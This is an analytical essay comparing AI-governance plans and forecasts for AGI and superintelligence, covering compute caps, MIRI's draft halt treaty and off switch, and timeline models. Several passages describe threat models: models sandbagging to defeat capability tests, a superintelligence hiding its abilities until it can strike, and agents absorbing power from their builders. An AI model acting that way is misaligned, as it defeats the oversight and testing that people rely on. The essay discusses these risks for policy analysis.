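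Better algorithms shorten the breakout time. One reader of the announcement thought this was the plan's main weakness, because monitoring large data centers does little to stop people from improving algorithms. A Narrow Path has two measures that could help. It would ban AIs that improve other AIs, leaving algorithmic progress to human researchers. It would also test models against people who do remote work, and treat any model that outperformed them as if it had crossed the compute threshold. In addition, developers would have to make sure an AI can't break out of its computing environment, and show before release which dangerous things it can't do.

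Each of these measures blocks ways of evading the others, but that doesn't show that together they would last 20 years. Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), a project from an event held to find weaknesses in the plan, concluded that even its own recommendations wouldn't guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. A reviewer highlighted two problems the project had raised. One was sandbagging, or hiding what a model can do, which would defeat the remote-worker test. The other was that countries have little incentive to join in Phase 0, since GUARD's rewards come only in Phase 1.

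The ban on AIs that improve other AIs drew the most argument. The group limited it to "found systems", its name for AI produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by people as code. Under this rule, GPT-4 could not have helped considerably to build GPT-5, but engineers could still use AI to design chips or transcribe meetings. One reader replied that nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, is a found system. Another had already predicted that the ban would be too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter.

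That objection is stronger now than it was in 2024, because the leading companies have come to rely on AI for coding and research, and the ban would outlaw their daily practice. But the acceleration METR found inside Anthropic also suggests that Miotti's group was right to worry about such acceleration.

### The Direct Institutional Plan

A treaty needs governments that want one, and Miotti's organization, ControlAI, has since tried to create that demand through legislatures. Its *Direct Institutional Plan* proposes designing policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then informing everyone relevant in the democratic process. ControlAI wrote in *Designing the DIP* that the plan applies the principles of *A Narrow Path*, and criticized other plans as secretive, slow and undemocratic. A ControlAI policy brief proposes turning national AI safety institutes into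 independent regulators. They would license developers whose models exceed set levels of computing power and general intelligence, and prohibit dangerous capabilities.

By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, but Britain still has no such law. ControlAI warns of superintelligence "in the next few years", which leaves little time to persuade legislators one at a time. Doing so may still be necessary, since Phase 0 needs legislatures to act.

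### Aguirre's dates

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) relies mainly on other people's forecasts for AGI. It reported in March 2025 that forecasters with good track records gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five, which puts the median between March 2027 and March 2030. Aguirre probably gave ranges because he was combining two questions, on "weak" and "full" AGI, from Metaculus, a forecasting site he co-founded.

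Aguirre gave no date for superintelligence. He expected AGI to lead to it by designing better versions of itself, and warned that AI might soon be improving itself in days or weeks. But he thought that if a few developers controlled AGI and felt no pressure to race, they could still stop there.

Aguirre defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent at one narrow task. A self-driving car is autonomous but also narrow, and GPT-4 was general but needed constant direction. Full AGI would also match or exceed top experts at essentially every cognitive task, which no human can do. This definition is close to the AI Futures Project's definition of TED-AI. Some of the forecasts Aguirre cited were for weaker systems, so they made the AI he wants to prevent look closer than it was.

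He also made his own case for an early date, using a table of abilities in which mid-2024 AI fell short of human experts. For each ability, he estimated the chances that it would come from larger models, from combining known techniques, or only from new techniques. He put the chance of needing new techniques at 5% for planning and 30% for "world models", meaning an understanding of how the world works. He concluded that AI was "quite on-track" to exceed human intelligence with existing or known methods.

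The estimates look less favorable when combined for twelve abilities that Aguirre thought an autonomous, general expert would need, from planning and originality to self-awareness. If the estimates were independent, there would be only a 17% chance that none of the twelve needed a new technique. Aguirre noted that the abilities tend to improve together, which raises the figure, but it can't exceed 70% because he gave world models alone a 30% chance of needing one. His estimates therefore imply at least a 30% chance that AGI would have to wait for a new technique, and probably a good deal more.

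Aguirre acknowledged that there could be surprises, but argued that "we should not bet on failure" because AI companies were spending several times what the Apollo program cost and employing thousands of the best technical people. That is persuasive, because a missing technique may not take long to find when so many people are looking. His claim that the vast majority of experts could no longer believe AGI was decades away is less convincing, because Erdil's median for full automation is still 2040 and Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder extends to 2070.

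### Caps for superintelligence, liability for AGI

Aguirre proposed capping training at 10²⁷ operations for any model and running speed at 10²⁰ operations per second for any AI system. Leading models at the time had used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations in training, so the training cap left room for a 10- to 100-fold increase. At the growth rate Aschenbrenner used, half an order of magnitude a year, the largest models would have reached that cap in early 2027, which is also the early end of the median range Aguirre cited.

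The cap on running speed is far above the 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second that a model like GPT-4 needs to keep up with a person reading or writing, but models that reason at length need far more. Aguirre estimated that OpenAI's o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² operations on a puzzle that a competent person solves in 10 to 100 seconds. To match that speed, o3 would need about 10²⁰ operations per second. The cap would therefore let a system like o3 reason at roughly human speed but not a hundred times faster.

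Keep the Future Human proposes that regulators count all the computation behind a model's output. If a company used a large model to produce training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total would include the computation used to train the large one. Aguirre expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to make fixed caps less effective, and he would let an international agency lower them.

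*Keep the Future Human* argues that compute caps could probably prevent runaway superintelligence, but that AGI might be built within them unless they were quite low. For AGI, it relies on legal liability. The developer of a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system would have to pay for any harm it did, even if nobody had been careless, and executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. Developers would return to ordinary liability if they made the system weak, narrow or passive, or proved that it was controllable.

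This part of the plan depends heavily on an early date. Aguirre also wanted licensing and safety standards, but the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in effect, and he feared there might not be that much time. Legislators could clarify liability immediately because developers are already responsible for damage they cause. In his example of how the caps could start, the US government asks companies to stop any training run above the limit, then gives chipmakers about a year to meet security requirements while it talks to other countries. Aguirre also endorsed A Narrow Path, but thought it would need even more political will than his own plan.

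### Why choose before AGI exists?

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre gives several reasons for stopping short of AGI instead of building it and then deciding whether it is safe. A company that has spent heavily on a system will want to use it, and other people will want to steal it. Governments can hardly take back a capability once it has spread. AGI could also improve itself, and a developer that decided to stay at human level would fall behind competitors that didn't.

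He also feared war. If the United States seemed close to AGI, China would have to assume either that the Americans couldn't control it, which would endanger everyone, or that they could, which would endanger China. Either way, China would have a strong motive to steal or destroy the project. The same would be true with the countries reversed, and the danger would start before anyone had built AGI.

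None of these reasons depends on AGI arriving in a particular year. They would apply just as well if it arrived in 2060, but a government that expected it then could put off the choice for a while.

Aguirre acknowledged that slower progress on curing diseases would be a real downside of waiting. He argued that waiting was still better because almost everyone would eventually receive the benefits, while rushing could lose everything. This argument assumes a fairly short wait. About 60 million people die each year, so cures delayed by 20 years would come too late for more than a billion people. Those people would still get whatever cures researchers found with the AI tools that Aguirre wants to keep, so the harm from waiting depends on how much those tools can do without AGI.

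### From six months to no date

The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads, has moved away from fixed periods in its campaigns. In March 2023, its open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend the time developing shared safety protocols. If they refused, the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium. No leading company paused. The institute's October 2025 statement called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. It sets no date for lifting the prohibition.

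A prohibition with conditions avoids the risk that a fixed-length pause will end before researchers have finished the work, but it may last indefinitely if nobody agrees on what counts as scientific consensus. Miotti's 20 years is a compromise that gives governments a period to plan around and allows time for a good deal of research. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also avoids relying on a date, and describes the arrival of superintelligence as hard to predict.

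### Early arrival or unsolved control?

| Proposal | Main premise |
|---|---|
| Adopt Phase 0 immediately | Superintelligence may be only a few years away |
| Prevent superintelligence for 20 years | Control is unsolved, and institutions and science take a long time to build |
| Ban AIs that improve other AIs | People can't follow or control changes at machine speed |
| Clarify liability before regulating | AGI may arrive before regulators are ready |
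| Cap training and running speed | Nobody could control superintelligence |
| Prohibit superintelligence until conditions are met (2025 statement) | Control is unsolved, and the public hasn't agreed |

Evidence that superintelligence will arrive later would weaken the case for hurrying but leave most of the prohibitions in place. A solution to the control problem would weaken the case for both plans more, even if superintelligence were due next year. Aguirre would still have other objections to AGI, including mass unemployment and the concentration of power. But control is the premise he has kept defending. His later essay, *Control Inversion*, argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who built them.

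Aguirre compares AI companies' plan to have each AI align the next one to a fern trying to control General Motors. The fern charms a first grader, who writes instructions for a second grader, and so on up to the company's chief executive. Each handover might seem to work, but Aguirre sees no reason to think the chief executive would do what the fern wants.

*Keep the Future Human* suggests that very different methods might produce AI with mathematically provable safety properties. It would let the international agency raise the compute caps only if developers could offer guarantees that strong.

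## Why does MIRI want a halt whatever the date?

MIRI relies even less on an arrival date than Miotti and Aguirre do. Its briefings and policy papers give loose date ranges for superintelligence instead of a median. MIRI argues that governments should prepare to stop AI development even if they have no idea when superintelligence will arrive.

### What MIRI has said about dates

In a September 2024 briefing, MIRI (2024) wrote that it would be uncomfortable ruling out superintelligence within "the next year or two" and would be surprised if it were still several decades away. The two years ended in September 2026 without superintelligence, but this hardly counts against MIRI, which had only declined to rule out an early arrival. Its claim about the later date could more easily prove wrong. MIRI will have misjudged the timeline if nobody stops AI development and superintelligence still hasn't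 arrived by 2050.

Later statements were just as loose. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, thought AI smarter than the smartest humans might come in the 2020s or 2030s. Both are on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, and they noted that the paper gave the team's views, not those of MIRI overall. The team's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cited forecasters whose medians for automating AI research ran from 2028 to 2033. In May 2026 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that he didn't think the world had 10 or 20 years to build up agreements slowly. A month earlier MIRI had used the word "imminent", which is stronger than any of these statements and hardly fits something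 that might not happen until the late 2030s.

### The argument and its weak points

MIRI's case, pieced together from these documents, has four steps:

1. Superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.
2. Nobody can say when someone will build it, and nobody can count on a warning.
3. Preparing to halt AI development takes years.
4. Governments should therefore start preparing now, whatever date they expect.

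The claim about extinction is the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. MIRI's researchers point out that nobody knows how to adjust the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers in a trained model to give it a particular goal. Companies haven't solved easier problems either, such as stopping users from tricking models into producing forbidden answers. If a superintelligence had the wrong goals, people might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

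None of this mentions a year, but the date still matters because the argument is about "present methods", and researchers who have until 2050 may understand AI far better than those who have until 2029. Barnett and Scher think alignment could take decades of dedicated effort, and if superintelligence arrives late, researchers would have those decades without a halt. MIRI could reply that the extra time won't help much if most researchers spend it making AI more capable.

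For readers who doubt that extinction is certain, MIRI's researchers argue that even a 10% chance is unacceptable. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least that probability to an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything. Bourgon's estimate varies between about 25% and 75% depending on the day. But the lower the probability of extinction, the more likely a halt is to delay enormous benefits. If superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, a halt would give up none of those benefits, because nobody would live to enjoy them. At a 10% chance of extinction, a halt has a 90% chance of delaying them, so it is worthwhile only if people use the time to make the danger much smaller.

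"Whatever the date" means whatever date a government thinks most likely, as long as it accepts a real chance of an early one. Someone who is sure that superintelligence can't arrive before 2060 has no need to start now, and MIRI can only argue that nobody should be so sure. Few people would dispute that the date is uncertain, given how often the AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts, though this doesn't make every date equally likely.

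The claim about warnings is partly about superintelligence itself, since MIRI argued in 2024 that a superintelligent adversary would hide its abilities and make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively. Weaker systems may still give warnings, and the swarm of agents that alarmed Amodei in 2026 arguably did. Barnett and Scher listed events that might serve as warnings, such as a small disaster or an AI that tries to do something harmful and fails, but observed that evidence that convinces some people doesn't convince others. A warning also achieves little if governments have no means of acting on it, which is a reason to prepare those means in advance.

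Some preparations would take much longer than others. In MIRI's draft timetable, governments would be monitoring every cluster of more than 10,000 AI chips on the first day of an agreement, those of more than 1,000 by day 10, and those of more than 100 by day 100. Extending monitoring to the smallest clusters covered would take two years. But this assumes that governments have already spent time tracking the larger clusters. Security features that would let inspectors monitor chips remotely might take another two to five years to develop, plus one or two years to add to existing chips.

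Bourgon thinks the American and Chinese leaders could already stop a lot of training by sending inspectors to data centers, if they were worried enough. So the years of preparation are mostly for reaching an agreement and making it last. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991.

### Building an off switch and using it

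MIRI's "off switch" would let governments halt advanced AI work without committing them to do so. To build it, they would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree on plans and a chain of command for a shutdown. Barnett and Scher suggested several levels, so that governments could stop only some activities or stop for a limited time. They knew that most people didn't yet see a need for a halt, so their main request was to "preserve the option". In 2026 MIRI still wanted a global halt, and proposed starting with the off switch if a halt wasn't politically possible yet.

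The argument supports the off switch over a much wider range of dates than it supports a halt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the off switch takes five years to build. A government that waits a decade to start would have it in fifteen years instead of five. If the government expects superintelligence soon, it might put the chance of an arrival in those ten extra years at 35%, and if it expects superintelligence late in the century, at 3%. Even a 3% chance of everyone dying justifies paying for chip registers and inspectors. It is a much weaker reason to stop frontier AI development today, because that would cost far more and most of the cost would fall in years when there was no danger.

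MIRI argues against waiting because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous AI. Once such an AI exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which takes much more intrusive monitoring. This argument is persuasive if AI is within a few years of automating its own research. If that is decades away, governments can build the off switch and wait some time before using it.

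### Where the date comes back

If superintelligence built with present methods would be fatal, people have to stop before they build it, whether that would have been in 2028 or 2058. The date does affect how soon they have to stop, and so what they give up. A halt in 2027 gives up one year of useful and fairly safe progress if superintelligence was due in 2028, but as much as thirty years if it was due in 2058.

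How long a halt needs to last depends mostly on how hard alignment is. MIRI's researchers think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. The date superintelligence would otherwise arrive also matters, because a halt is unlikely to stop all progress. If secret projects and small improvements in algorithms continued at a tenth of the normal pace, superintelligence that was two years away would take 20 years to arrive, and superintelligence that was ten years away would take 100.

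### The alternatives to a halt

Barnett and Scher compared the off switch and halt with three alternatives. In a US national project, the government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere, much as Aschenbrenner expected. The light-touch scenario continues the present arrangement, in which companies make most of the decisions. Under a threat of sabotage, countries keep each other's AI weak by threatening to disrupt any project that goes too far. That works only while each country can see what the others are doing and act in time. Barnett and Scher rated the risks as follows:

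| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Authoritarian or other lasting bad order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgments based on how Barnett and Scher describe each scenario, and they describe a halt that works. They list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but the ratings don't seem to include the risk that countries sign an agreement and then cheat. A fairer comparison would multiply the halt's advantages by the chance that it holds.

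The date matters most for the light-touch scenario. Barnett and Scher don't expect that scenario to last, because governments will want control over AI that can help design weapons. If superintelligence is 25 years away, a government could leave companies alone for several years and still change course, but if it is two years away, there may be no chance to try another policy.

### What the draft agreement would do

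*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a halt in which the two leading members, the United States and China, could each veto changes. MIRI's researchers want the halt to cover every country. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

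| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Permitted training above 10²² operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, together | Only in monitored facilities |

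MIRI's main cap on training is a thousandth of Aguirre's. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above it, which people could keep using. MIRI's researchers set the cap low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, and because better algorithms would make models trained under the cap more capable by the time an agreement took effect.

The chip limit supports the training cap by slowing down anyone who trains in secret. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴.

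Better algorithms would undermine these limits, as they would Aguirre's. If algorithms become roughly three times as efficient each year for five more years, 16 chips could do in three days what now takes them two years. The agreement would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

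Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. MIRI's researchers estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, so this looks feasible for those companies. They acknowledge that it would be much harder to catch a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers.

Governments also have a reason to hurry that doesn't depend directly on when superintelligence arrives. The need for computation is falling, so a halt could become unenforceable first. But if algorithms keep improving that quickly, superintelligence is also less likely to be decades away.

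The coalition would start with measures such as sanctions against countries that broke the rules or never signed. As a last resort, members could sabotage AI projects with cyberattacks or destroy AI hardware by military force.

The agreement would have no end date. MIRI's researchers suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and governments have strong controls against misuse. They would also want a cautious, globally monitored project to develop superintelligence. Because Washington and Beijing would both have to agree, the more reluctant of the two would decide when the halt ended. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

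### Objections and replies

If governments stopped AI development in 2027 and no danger appeared for years, the public might decide that the warnings had been false and refuse to support a later halt that was needed. Barnett and Scher accept that false alarms could be harmful, but leave open how to balance acting too early against acting too late. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that the benefits lost to a halt trouble him. He considers the slowing of nuclear power a tragedy, because governments gave up a huge amount of good over risks that didn't justify it.

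MIRI's main reply is that people can recover from stopping too early but not from stopping too late. Its researchers also sketch a gradual route. It begins with joint declarations and information sharing between the United States and China, moves on to advance notice of large training runs, and reaches the full agreement only at the fourth of six stages. Bourgon suggests an even smaller first step, in which both countries agree to bar companies from openly releasing models with dangerous abilities, such as expert hacking. Each government could easily check whether the other's companies were complying. The gradual route answers the worry about political support well. Patients who would have benefited from faster medical research would still lose out, but not until more people accept the need for a halt.

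An open-ended halt might also collapse. MIRI's researchers concede that leaders could have to choose between letting a secret project get ahead and abandoning the agreement so they can build superintelligence themselves. Countries have abandoned arms treaties before. The 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles was meant to be permanent, but the United States left it in 2019. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions.

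Bourgon doesn't expect this kind of agreement to work for 50 years, and calls it a stopgap that might last 10 or 20. The halt is supposed to last until researchers solve alignment, but the agreement could fail before then. A sudden collapse would be especially dangerous if countries had been stockpiling chips. For this reason, the draft would allow limits on chip production, but it wouldn't require them.

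Amodei opposed the 2023 pause because he thought researchers couldn't yet make good use of the time. His argument suggests another objection to a halt, which is that if each generation of models makes safety research more productive, a halt should wait for better models. MIRI's researchers respond to a related proposal, to have AI do the alignment research. They argue that early AGIs may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also need those AIs to be aligned already, or would have to get useful work out of unaligned ones.

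That is a good reason not to rely on automated alignment research, but people might learn more from studying stronger models. Still, Amodei himself thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and a halt would leave those available. The draft would also let its technical body exempt safety evaluations from the training cap. The objection was therefore stronger in 2023 than it is now. A halt in 2027 would deprive researchers only of what they could learn from models more capable than today's, and MIRI thinks building those is the main danger.

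## Do the dates agree once they refer to the same kind of AI?

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put Anthropic's and OpenAI's timelines at "2027 and 2028", but the dates refer to different kinds of AI. Anthropic meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel laureates in most fields, while OpenAI's 2028 target was for an automated researcher that might still need supervision. OpenAI gave the later date to the weaker system, so if both dates were forecasts, the companies disagreed by more than a year.

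### One ladder of milestones

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Terms at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern | Complete well-defined research tasks under direction | OpenAI's September 2026 goal |
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace a leading company's software engineers | AI 2027's superhuman coder, which is slightly stronger |
| Automated AI researcher | Replace the company's human researchers too | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR), Aschenbrenner's AGI |
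| Powerful AI or TED-AI | Match top experts in most or virtually all cognitive work | Anthropic's powerful AI, Aguirre's full AGI |
| Superintelligence | Far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The AI that Aschenbrenner, MIRI and Plan A date |

OpenAI's automated researcher is the hardest to place. An SAR would make human researchers obsolete, but OpenAI's system might do only part of the research, under supervision, and the company might still need many programmers. It therefore belongs somewhere between the research intern and the SAR, and treating it as an AC is a guess.

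Powerful AI and TED-AI are similar enough to put on the same step. Amodei's powerful AI has to be smarter than a Nobel laureate, whereas the AI Futures Project's TED-AI only has to equal the top experts. But a TED-AI has to do so on "virtually all" tasks, which is broader than the "most relevant fields" Amodei requires.

Aguirre's definition of full AGI belongs on the same step, but his dates belong on a lower one because some of the forecasts he used were for weaker systems. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform humans only at most economically valuable work, which helps explain how Brockman could think the company had already reached it. *A Narrow Path* gives one range for AGI and superintelligence together, so its dates cover two steps.

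AI may also not reach these capability levels in this order. In the AI Futures Project's list, AI far exceeds the best human AI researchers before it matches top experts in other fields. The project calls its method of translating from research skill to general skill "very rough".

### From a lower milestone to superintelligence

To convert a date for a lower milestone into a date for superintelligence, one adds the time between the two. Early in 2026, Lifland told AXRP that his median estimate of the time from the AC to superintelligence was two years. In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project's model gave one year for the same gap with Kokotajlo's median settings.

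If OpenAI's target of March 2028 refers to an AC, Kokotajlo's estimate of the gap would put superintelligence in March 2029, and Lifland's would put it in March 2030. Both dates fit Aschenbrenner's forecast of superintelligence by the end of the decade. But Lifland also saw about a one in five chance that the gap would be ten years or more. A ten-year gap would put superintelligence in March 2038, about eight years later than Aschenbrenner's forecast.

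Two forecasters can also agree on when superintelligence will arrive but disagree on when an AC will. Someone who expects an AC in 2028 and superintelligence ten years later gives the same date for superintelligence, 2038, as someone who expects an AC in 2036 and a two-year gap. Governments would have ten years to study AIs that can replace programmers in the first case and two in the second.

Adding the median gap to the median AC date usually gives too early a median date for superintelligence. Lifland's medians were 2032 for the AC and about 2036 for superintelligence, which are four years apart, although his median gap was only two years. This happens because the AC could arrive very late and the gap could be very long, but neither can fall far below its median. In an invented example, the AC is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2030 or 2035, and the gap is equally likely to be one, two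 or six years. The medians add up to 2032, but only four of the nine possible combinations bring superintelligence by then, and the median of the nine is 2034.

### Why forecasters disagree about the gap

Much of the difference between Kokotajlo's gap and Lifland's came from one setting in the model: how quickly AIs improve at research taste. Research taste is the judgment to choose good experiments and learn from them. Kokotajlo set it at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Using Lifland's figure with Kokotajlo's other settings lengthens the gap from 1 year to 1.75 years. Lifland raised his figure to 2.3 in August after seeing early results from a new test of research taste.

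The model also leaves out developments that could shorten a long gap, such as AI designing and manufacturing better chips. Lifland allowed for this in December 2025 by raising the chance of a gap under three years from 43% to 60%. According to the AI Futures Project, Halstead instead gave each simulation in August a maximum time from AC to TED-AI, which was equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or unlimited. At least half of his simulations therefore took no more than five years. Both corrections are judgments, and they affect the result about as much as the model's settings do.

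The length of the gap may depend on when it starts. In 17% of all simulations of the December model, self-improvement accelerated at least as sharply as in AI 2027. Among the simulations where AI automated coding in 2027, the share was about 35%. Kokotajlo doubted that early arrival makes takeoff faster. He thought a late takeoff might be extremely fast because the world would have many more chips by then.

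A forecast for a higher milestone can move later by more than the forecast for a lower one if the expected gap between them grows. In April 2025, Lifland added one year to his superhuman coder median of 2030 to get 2031 for TED-AI. By January 2026, his TED-AI median was January 2035, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). His median for automated coding had become only two years later, so roughly half of the TED-AI delay came from the extra time he allowed between the two milestones.

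Governments could also lengthen the gap deliberately. In Plan A, AI development pauses at TED-AI in the mid-2030s (Rodriguez and Cox 2026, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo), and superintelligence arrives in 2040. In that scenario, adding one or two years to the TED-AI date would give too early a date for superintelligence.

### The plans on one scale

The table adds one to ten years to every date for a milestone below superintelligence. One year is Kokotajlo's gap between the AC and superintelligence, and ten years is roughly Lifland's 80th percentile for the same gap. The gap should be somewhat shorter for powerful AI and TED-AI, but Lifland's median time from AC to TED-AI was only 1.25 years, so the error is small compared with the range.

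| Plan or author | Published | AI it dates | Stated date | Kind of statement | Date for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | Superintelligence | By the end of the decade | Forecast | By 2030 |
| Aschenbrenner's investor letter | November 2026 | None named | Three years' progress in 2027 | Implied | 2028–2029, on his slower 2024 path |
| MIRI briefing | September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possible within a year or two, surprising if several decades away | Loose forecast | Before about 2050 |
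| Bourgon of MIRI | May 2026 | Superintelligence | The world doesn't have 10 or 20 years | Implied | Before 2036 or 2046 |
| *A Narrow Path* | October 2024 | AGI or superintelligence | Late 2027 to late 2039 | Forecast | Late 2027 to 2049 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | March 2025 | AGI | Median between March 2027 and March 2030 | Other people's forecasts | 2028–2040 |
| Anthropic's web post | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Forecast | Late 2027 to early 2037 |
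| Amodei | June 2026 | Powerful AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Conditional on scaling laws | Mid-2028 to mid-2038 |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Superintelligence | December 2027 | Scenario set in the most likely year | December 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | Conditional on no slowdown | 2028–2037 |
| Plan A | July 2026 | Superintelligence | 2030 without a deal, 2040 with one | Conditional, target | 2030 or 2040 |
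| OpenAI | October 2025, repeated in 2026 | Automated researcher | March 2028 | Target | March 2029 to March 2038 |
| Altman | February 2026 | Early superintelligence | Around early 2028 | Forecast | Around early 2028 |

Two of the plans have no newer date to compare. ControlAI has warned of superintelligence "in the next few years", and the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement gives no date.

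The plans agree closely only if takeoff is short. With a one-year gap to superintelligence, the latest dates from Aschenbrenner, Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI Futures Project all put superintelligence between 2028 and 2030 if nobody slows development. With a ten-year gap, the dates based on powerful AI, the SAR and OpenAI's target move to 2037 or 2038, while Aschenbrenner's and Altman's stay the same because they are already for superintelligence. MIRI and *A Narrow Path* give ranges wide enough to fit either result.

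OpenAI's two dates are hard to reconcile. Altman expected "early versions" of superintelligence around February 2028, a month before the company's target for an automated researcher that still works under supervision. Either he meant something modest by "early versions" or the company's target is very cautious.

The agreement is also weaker evidence because the plans are not independent. Miotti and MIRI both relied partly on other people's forecasts, and the introduction to AI 2027, by the AI Futures Project, cites predictions by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that AGI would arrive within five years.

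The plans' dates differ more from some outside forecasts than from each other. Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defines powerful AI more precisely and puts the chance of it arriving by then at about 6%. Converting dates can't remove this disagreement, because both predictions are about the same kind of AI and the same deadline.

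People can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil is that Erdil trusts benchmarks less as a measure of progress toward human-level AI. If Erdil is right, rapid progress on benchmarks will continue for years without bringing AGI much closer.

### Uneven capability

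The ladder works best if AI's abilities rise together, and they haven't. By late 2026 AI had found a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, an achievement that belongs near the top of the ladder. But people still set the research priorities at the AI laboratories, and AI hadn't reached the SAR's level in running a research program.

AI ability is similarly uneven within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AIs' 50% time horizon is around 20 times longer on a class of software tasks that take little effort and few resources to check than on METR's tasks. The researcher had expected a factor of about four. The horizon is two or three times shorter on randomly selected work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks.

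The longest and shortest of these horizons therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals almost two years of progress. Two forecasters using the same trend could date "AI that can do a month of programming" two years apart only because they have different kinds of programming in mind.

AI's research taste may be uneven too. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but the test used tasks with verifiable results. Much of the judgment in choosing a research program can't be checked that way.

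Because of this unevenness, small differences in a definition can move a date by years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that expert work consists of twenty skills, and AI masters eleven by 2026, nineteen by 2028 and the last in 2036. AGI arrives in 2026 if it means mastering most of the skills, in 2028 if it means 95%, and in 2036 if it means all. One reader told the AI Futures Project that its definition was useless unless it specified what "virtually all" meant. The reader compared leaving the term vague to predicting when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light, since reaching 99% is much harder than 98%.

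Progress in AI research may also be a poor guide to progress in other fields. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks AI's need for large amounts of data matters less in AI research because companies can generate the data. In fields where they can't, expert-level AI could arrive years after an SAR, unless the SAR finds a way to learn from less data.

### Attempts to define AGI measurably

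In December 2025 the AI Futures Project gave TED-AI a numerical threshold. An AI qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the present-day United States economy, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to do all these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power. Using the economy of a fixed date is sensible because the threshold would otherwise change as people moved into jobs that AI couldn't yet do.

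For superintelligence, the group measures ability in standard deviations, a unit of how far someone is from the average. The AI has to be ahead of the best human by twice the distance between the best human and the median professional:

*AI − best human = 2 × (best human − median professional)*

If the best human is 3 standard deviations above the median, superintelligence begins at 9 standard deviations. On a normal curve, only about one person in nine billion billion would be that able. The definition is precise but hardly measurable, because no one that able has ever lived, so there is nobody to compare an AI with.

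The AC has a more practical problem, because no company has to choose between its engineers and its coding AIs. Another reader pointed out that there may be a long period between when losing the engineers would be a disaster and when the company no longer needs them. The group acknowledged the weakness and asked for better ideas.

One suggestion was to compare a company's spending on AI with its payroll. That would be much easier to measure, but it might date the milestone too early. OpenAI still employs programmers, even though its median researcher was already using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to about $150,000, which is as much as many programmers earn.

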